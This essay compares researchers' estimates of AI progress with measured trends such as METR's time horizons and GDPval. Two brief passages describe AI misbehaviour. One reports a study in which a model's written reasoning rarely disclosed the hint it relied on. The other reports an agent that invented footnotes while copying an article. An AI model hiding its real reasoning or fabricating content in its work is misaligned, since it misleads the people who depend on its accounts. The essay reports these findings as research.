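*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) tested an AI tutor on 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor as in a well-taught class on the same material, and in less time. However, the study compared the AI tutor with a class, which is easier to outperform than a personal human tutor.

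A trial by Google and the education company Eedi in British secondary schools made the more direct comparison. Human tutors supervised a Google model and approved about three quarters of its messages with little or no editing. The students it helped solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for students who had only a human tutor. The trial had just 165 students, and it tested the model together with a human supervisor.

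Other trials show that a chatbot can give good answers without teaching well. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the control group during practice, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm, but its users did no better than the control group in the exam.

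These trials lasted weeks at most, and a school needs someone who can keep a child working for a year. Still, software has matched human tutors in several controlled experiments, so this area can't be at 2 percent unless most of what Hall meant by training lies outside the lessons.

Thore Husfeldt's answer of less than 0.5 percent is harder to judge because "human understandable explanation" could mean two things. If it means explaining a topic so that a person can follow it, language models do this routinely, and the projection was wrong by a wide margin. If it means accurately explaining why a program reached a decision, progress is much less certain.

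A model's explanation can be clear and still false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Human level may also be a low standard here, because psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give confident but mistaken reasons for their own choices.

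### Answers that are hard to score

Timothy Meese's 5 percent may describe how much scientists have learned about human vision. If so, a camera that recognises faces better than a person would not be evidence for or against his estimate. Christiano noticed this too, and although he thought machines were near or past human level at early vision, he wasn't sure why Meese's answer was on the list.

Knowledge representation has a different problem, because it is unclear what Murray Shanahan's 10 percent referred to. In 1992 researchers in the field wanted to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that a computer could reason with. One of the field's tests, the Winograd Schema Challenge, asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". By 2019, language models got more than 90 percent of these right. If Shanahan's figure referred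 to the tasks, the field has moved far beyond 17 percent. If it referred to knowledge that people can read and correct, language models succeeded mostly through a method that doesn't pursue that goal.

Francesca Rossi's area, constraint reasoning, includes finding out which conditions people care about. Language models can now draft a list of these conditions from an ordinary description, but they still make mistakes. It is unclear how much of the 90 percent she estimated was left is covered by this ability. For big data analysis, there is no sensible human level to compare with, because no person can read a billion records.

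Hanson gave no specific test for probability-related AI either, but a video program that impressed him in 2012 gives some idea of what has changed. It described short clips of simple actions and was right about a quarter of the time. Ordinary commercial models can now describe such clips in several sentences, usually accurately, though they often lose track of events in longer videos.

### Could the progress be an illusion?

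Hanson's general defence against evidence of this kind is that impressive demonstrations like those that misled him in 1983 keep appearing. He thinks "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain" because our minds feel simple to us and introspection reveals little of their complexity.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon match people at everything, but it is a weaker defence of the fractions. A demonstration shows a system at its best on a problem its makers chose, whereas several of the results above come from controlled trials or from puzzles the developers hadn't seen. The projections can also be wrong even if machines are still well below human level. If analogy is at 20 or 30 percent, for example, the projected 8.5 percent is too low.

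Hanson's remark about distances also applies to his respondents. If people can't see most of the complexity in their minds, a researcher who says her area has come 5 percent of the way is estimating a distance she mostly can't see. Hanson could reply that hidden complexity makes people too optimistic, so the true fractions were even lower. But then the subfields should have moved even less than projected.

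A better objection is that benchmarks are narrower than the fields they represent. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, a test made up of realistic tasks from many occupations, which OpenAI assembled with the help of hundreds of experts. Soon after the test's release, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet the economic effects of AI remained muted, so even a carefully designed test seems to have left out a lot of what workers do.

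This matters more for HLMI than for single subfields. One weak area can make a machine useless for a job, so we would expect muted economic effects if language and reasoning had advanced quickly but memory and robotics had not. Those effects are therefore weak evidence of how far language has advanced.

The objection can defend a projection only if benchmarks cover a very small part of the field. The projection from Cardie's answer could still be right if machines were at human level in a third of language and had made no progress in the rest. For the projection from Mitchell's answer, the share at human level would have to be a twelfth of analogy, and for Hall's, less than a fiftieth of training. The last two shares seem too small to be plausible.

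The defence holds up best in its claim that physical skills lag behind. Robots are much further from human level than language models are, and the projections for robotics come closest to being right. Wiblin also gives examples of slow progress outside robotics. In his review of the evidence from 2026, AI makes a breakthrough in mathematics but still struggles to run a business. He gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible.

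However, caution no longer clearly favours the slow projections. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Stefan Schubert (2026) recalls that many people used to dismiss human-level AI within a few decades because the case for it rested on hunches and long chains of argument rather than clear empirical trends. He shares some of these conservative instincts, but thinks they may have favoured long timelines only until five or ten years ago. Hanson's sample does not easily meet the demand for clear empirical trends, since it consists of about fifteen people's impressions.

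### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson has continued to expect a long wait. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. In the magazine feature, which most likely appeared in 2022 or early 2023, he said AGI "probably won't be here until 2150". He described his uncertainty as wide, but was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come in the next thirty years, and said he would be happy to bet on it.

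That date is about 130 years away, somewhat sooner than the two to four centuries he had projected for ordinary software. In an early 2023 blog post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he again wrote of a much longer period. He expected that, if past trends continue, the world economy would enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries" and might then double every few months or faster. On the podcast Cognitive Revolution, he also discussed a pause in innovation that could last several centuries, which would delay AI along with other technologies.

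By 2024, the subfield answers were only one of Robin Hanson's reasons for his position. *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, written by his opponent in a debate that year, describes the position as hard to summarise because so many separate claims and studies supported it. Poor results for the subfield fractions therefore needn't change his mind much.

Another of Hanson's reasons is based on who gets paid, a measure he seems to prefer to benchmarks. Far more money goes to people than to machines, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. He says it will be time to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share of income is high, but that this share has long been very low and has risen very slowly.

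The share is still low. AI revenue of $100 billion would be less than 0.1 percent of a world economy that produces more than $110 trillion a year. But Wiblin begins his list of evidence from 2026 with the explosive growth of that revenue, so "very slowly" is out of date. A small share also gives little warning when it grows exponentially. If it tripled every year, it would go from 0.1 percent to 10 percent in a little over four years. Few people would expect it to triple for that long, but the example shows that Hanson's measure can mislead in the same way as an early fraction on the wrong scale.

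### Fractions, pace or scale?

A projection can fail because the expert misjudged the fraction of the distance covered, because the pace later changed, or because equal distances on her scale took unequal amounts of work. The result looks much the same in each case, but the correction differs.

Today's systems alone can't tell us whether progress in language sped up after 2013 or Cardie's estimate of 20 percent was too low. Suppose, for illustration, that language is now 90 percent of the way to human level. If her estimate was right, the field covered the next 70 percent in thirteen years, at more than five times its earlier average pace. If the pace never changed, the field had already covered about 55 percent by 2013, far more than she estimated.

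Faster progress is probably most of the explanation for language. Kautz had noticed acceleration by 2016, and growth in training compute and the spread of deep learning are plausible causes. The speed surprised even people who already expected a lot from AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky bet publicly on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave it an 8 percent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Christiano had said beforehand that the result would be mostly noise, and one event can't show that his estimate was unreasonable.

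For computer-assisted training, the error seems more likely to be in Hall's estimate of the fraction of progress already made. VanLehn's experiments were finished before she gave that estimate, so later acceleration can't explain why their results conflict with it. Either she gave little weight to the lessons that computers already taught well, or she had a much larger goal in mind.

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a misleading scale. The best model scored 0.5 percent in March 2026, about six years after GPT-3. Someone who took that score as the fraction of the distance to human level covered in those six years would have projected nearly 1,200 more years. Six months later the best score was above 60 percent. Progress may also have sped up if developers worked specifically on this kind of game after the test came out. But the first score was so low partly because a system gets almost no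 credit until it can explore, remember and plan well enough to finish a level.

Robotic grasping may have the same problem. A hand that drops an object once in ten attempts is useless for most jobs, so a robotics researcher could reasonably report 1 percent even if much of the necessary work were already done. Nobody will know whether this is the case until robots either improve suddenly or keep improving slowly.

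Someone could separate some of these explanations by asking Hanson's respondents again what fraction of the distance their subfields covered in the original twenty years, given what they know now. If Cardie still said 20 percent for 1993 to 2013, that would suggest that the pace of progress had changed. If she now said 50 percent, that would suggest that her first answer was too low or used the wrong scale, and her reasons for changing it might show which.

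## Do measured trends give a better projection?

Cardie's and Hall's estimates are impressions of distance, and asking them again would not change that. A forecaster can instead fit a curve to several years of measurements and see when it reaches human level. This makes the expert's fraction unnecessary, but someone still has to choose what to measure, which curve to fit and where human level lies.

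### Measured progress before deep learning

Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, published an early collection of such measurements in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She looked at how fast programs had improved and tried to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of faster hardware.

| Domain | Progress |
|---|---|
| Logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | Performance rose 5–15% a year |
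| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades |
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades |
| Mixed integer programming, used in planning | Some programs doubled in speed every year |
| Physics simulations | Large gains, roughly half of them from hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

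Hanson cites a 2013 finding that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Hardware therefore accounted for between half and two thirds of the progress, so extending these trends means assuming that hardware will keep improving.

The domains have no common unit, so rates of progress in Go and factoring can't be compared. But a trend within one domain could be quite useful. In March 2013, the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Go player Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone head start. If programs improved by one stone a year, they would have needed no head start by about 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a much stronger player than Ishida, in 2016, so the trend was somewhat too slow but close. Most subfields have nothing like the handicap stone, which directly measures the distance to a human player.

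The machine learning trend predicted later progress less well. Grace includes an email from Yann LeCun about an image-recognition contest in October 2012, in which Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15 percent, against 25 percent for everyone else. Deep learning's rise began with that contest, and AI Impacts later added to its summary of her findings that machine learning had progressed faster since 2013. Anyone who had extended the flattening curve would have made the same mistake as many of Hanson's respondents, because researchers were about to change their method.

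Grace also warns that progress that slows on one scale always accelerates on another. For example, an extra percentage point of accuracy probably adds more to the usefulness of translation software at 90 percent than at 30. She adds that what is easy to measure may improve faster than what people care about. For example, it is easier to test speech recognition under fixed conditions than to find out in how many situations it works.

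### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures different tasks in a common unit, the time a skilled person needs to do them.

METR first hires specialists to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people usually attempt each task, but that METR had no valid timings for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

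An AI agent then gets six attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The constant α reflects the agent's ability, and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50 percent when the right-hand side is zero, or log₂ t = α/β. This value of t is the 50 percent time horizon.

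METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So the 50 percent success rate is largely an average over tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

A stricter success rate gives a much shorter horizon. In METR's original set of tasks, β averages roughly 0.6, which puts the 80 percent horizon at a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon at about a two-hundredth. An agent with a two-hour 50 percent horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 36 seconds. METR says it can't measure the 99 percent horizon accurately, because it would need many more very short tasks. The ratio also depends on the curve assumed. If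 every minute of work carries the same risk of failure, as Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests, the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They projected that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results carry over to real work. METR later estimated that the horizon may have doubled every four months since 2024.

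The projection depends heavily on whether we measure progress in minutes or in doublings. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. If human level means a month of work, or 167 hours, then measured in minutes, AI had covered 0.04 percent of the distance in the four years since 2019 and would need another 10,000 years at that rate. Measured in doublings, it had 11.3 left, which would take about six and a half years at seven months each.

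GPT-5 gives some idea of which unit works better. Counting minutes would have given a forecast of about 6 minutes for August 2025, and doubling every seven months would have given about 71. METR measured 137 minutes. This is clear evidence against counting minutes, but it isn't a fair test of the seven-month figure, because METR calculated that figure only in 2025.

The series has since reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, describe the plot as ending there. They think it would be difficult to add tasks longer than the current longest, which take people about 30 hours.

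They also found that multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond the present tasks, the relationship between task length and difficulty could flatten again or become steeper, and a straight line fitted to the old data would not predict either change.

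### Do other domains follow the same trend?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the closest measured counterpart to asking specialists about one subfield after another. It estimates time horizons for nine existing benchmarks, mostly from published scores. Some of its figures for how long the tasks take humans are rough. One METR researcher timed himself on 28 competition mathematics problems, and based his estimates for programming puzzles on how long similar ones had taken him when preparing for job interviews.

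| Domain | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's screen or websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | No meaningful trend |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The long horizons in science and mathematics suggest that its software tasks were not unusually favorable to AI, but agents lag far behind in computer use, even though it seems easy. In one computer-use benchmark, more than 75 percent of the failures that researchers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right step.

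The Tesla figure comes from how far cars travel before a driver intervenes, and drivers may use the system mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the figure may describe Tesla better than self-driving as a whole.

### How long does a slow domain lag?

Suppose software has a horizon of 100 minutes and computer use has one of 2 minutes, and both double every four months. Computer use needs log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings to reach software's current horizon, which takes about 23 months. It will also reach every later horizon about 23 months after software does, whether that horizon is a day of work or a month.

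If computer use doubles more slowly, the lag depends on the mark as well:

| Doubling time for computer use | Lag in reaching 8 hours | Lag in reaching 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 8 months | 4.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 20 months | 12.4 years | 18.3 years |

With exponential growth, then, a huge difference in level affects the projection less than a moderate difference in growth rate. Level matters much more in a constant-pace projection, where an answer of 5 percent gives 380 years and an answer a fiftieth as large, 0.1 percent, gives almost 20,000. Much of the disagreement between Hanson's projection of centuries and METR's projection of years comes from whether they assume a constant pace or exponential growth.

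The forecast for a broadly capable system depends on progress in the slow domains that system needs. METR had data on few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains generally catch up or stagnate. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, mostly require skills that none of the benchmarks test.

The study's main results also have no series for robotic grasping or tutoring, though Hanson's respondents covered both. Someone could time people emptying a dishwasher and count how often a robot finishes the same job, but a forecast would need several years of comparable results.

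### When longer tasks are not much harder

A time horizon makes sense only if AI does worse on long tasks than on short ones. This is only weakly true of videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly about clips under 2 minutes and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50 percent until videos were longer than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long film may require only two or three scenes, so the film's length is a poor measure of the question's difficulty.

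The same problem may affect much of ordinary office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate the answers of 41 language models to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US economy. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took people ten times as long. In 11 of 22 groups of occupations, including healthcare support and law, task length and success had no clear relationship.

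Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of tasks that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. They prefer not to rely on this figure, for good reason. Doubling the length of a task lowers success by only about 2 percentage points, so a model that improves by 2 points at every task length can complete tasks twice as long at the same success rate.

Success rates suggest more gradual progress. On tasks that take about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 models would complete most of the tasks to a just sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

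These percentages also cover only selected parts of jobs. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, 69 percent, but the survey excluded purely physical tasks, such as replacing a valve. Each task came with all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in 700 words or less.

Because the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on any single test, it is useful for comparing models or detecting a change in the overall pace of AI progress. However, its scale isn't tied to human performance, so a forecaster can't read off when AI will reach human level. Like an average, the index can also keep rising because of gains in mathematics and programming while computer use barely improves.

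### When a score reaches human level

GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), shows what can happen when a trend does reach human level. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which are based on their own work in 44 occupations and take an expert about 7 hours on average. Other experts compare the results of people and models without being told which is which.

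In the first results, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human version in 47.6 percent of comparisons. The scores of OpenAI's own models had risen roughly linearly, so a forecaster could have expected parity, which GPT-5.2 soon reached. But Epoch AI described muted economic effects, and anyone who took parity to mean that AI could do these jobs would have expected larger ones.

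Slow adoption explains some of this. A new tool can be good enough for a job long before most employers reorganise the work around it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, which is why they wanted to measure ability directly.

GDPval also leaves out difficult parts of the work. Its instructions contain the full context, whereas employees often have to find out what their client wants. The models did worse when the researchers removed some of this context. The test also excludes physical work, tasks that depend on talking to other people and tasks that require a company's own software. An accountant may need 7 hours to prepare a report and several weeks to get the right figures from colleagues, but GDPval tests only the preparation of the report.

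One of Epoch AI's researchers looked for this gap by giving AI agents three tasks from his own job. One agent built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but many of the copy's results were wrong. Another wrote an article, and after giving it about forty comments, he would still rather have rewritten the article from scratch. The third task was to copy a finished article from a shared document to two websites, which usually takes him about two hours. In the best attempt, the agent transferred the main text to one site and then invented the footnotes.

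His forecast for the third task shows how a measured trend can help predict when AI will be able to do real work. He estimated that a general horizon of five hours might correspond to only three minutes for computer use. A two-hour task is 40 times as long, or about 5.3 doublings. If the horizon doubled every six months, agents would have an even chance of completing such a task in late 2028, and if it doubled every four months, in late 2027. He guessed mid-2028. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would spend his time on whatever AI still did badly.

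METR gives a similar warning about its own measure. An agent with an 8-hour horizon can do roughly what a new employee or a freelancer could do in 8 hours, while someone who knows the project well would finish the same work much faster. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

Models also tend to improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, and Ord notes that all of METR's tasks could be checked this way. METR suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon. Both effects make measured progress faster than progress across all work.

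### Which number counts as human level?

A time horizon has no natural endpoint, because people can work on a project for years. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) therefore extends METR's trend to four endpoints, measured in working time: a day (8 hours), a week (40), a month (167) and a year (2,000). The table shows how much the choice of endpoint matters, starting from a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR can measure reliably.

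| Human mark | Doublings needed | Wait if it doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 0 | Already passed | Already passed |
| Workweek | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Workmonth | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Workyear | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

Even switching the task length from a day to a year changes the projected date by only a few years, far less than switching from Hanson's lowest fraction to his highest. But METR can test only the day-long threshold, because all its tasks are shorter than 40 hours. The dates for longer tasks assume that the curve keeps its shape where there is no data.

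Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 adds another 2.3 doublings, or 9 months at the faster rate. Requiring 99 percent instead of 50 adds about 7.7, or 31 months, if METR's curve still holds at that success rate. A company might accept 80 percent for a first draft of a program, since an employee can throw away a bad one, but it would not accept that for paying salaries.

None of this helps much with short tasks that AI still can't do. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* mentions simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded at about 73 percent of them and the best systems at a little over 40 percent, at a time when software horizons were much longer than two minutes. AI could also find information in texts that most people would need days to read. An 8-hour software horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do everything a person can do in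 8 hours, or even in 2 minutes.

Other benchmarks also stop measuring progress once a model answers nearly all the questions correctly, because the few it misses may be faulty or ambiguous. On a test of graduate-level science questions, METR found that the relationship between how long a question takes humans and how often models answer it correctly weakened as scores approached the maximum. A benchmark can therefore become uninformative just as models approach human level, and scores on its replacement may not be comparable.

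### What the two methods assume

A measured trend and a researcher's fraction are more alike than they seem, since both extend a past pace:

| | Researchers' fractions | Measured trends |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Memory of about twenty years in an area | Test results, often from less than ten years |
| What stays constant | The share of the distance covered each year | The growth rate on a chosen scale |
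| Human level | Whatever the researcher had in mind | A number the forecaster picks |
| Coverage | Any area with experienced researchers | Areas with repeatable tests |
| Likely error | Too long if progress accelerates | Too early if the tests omit difficult work |

People can usually check a measured trend much sooner than a dated forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes doing this by fitting a trend only to earlier models and comparing its predictions with later ones. With a doubling time of four to seven months, a serious error would show up within a year or two. By contrast, people still disagree after fourteen years about what some of the fractions reported to Hanson referred to.

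A trend can pass such a check without measuring the right thing. METR's horizon could keep doubling on schedule while robots still drop dishes, and a researcher with twenty years of work on robotic hands would know about that problem even if no benchmark measured it. For software and mathematics, where tests are plentiful, the measured trend is clearly the better starting point. For grasping, a forecaster still has little choice but to ask people like Aaron Dollar how far the field has come and what a good test would look like.
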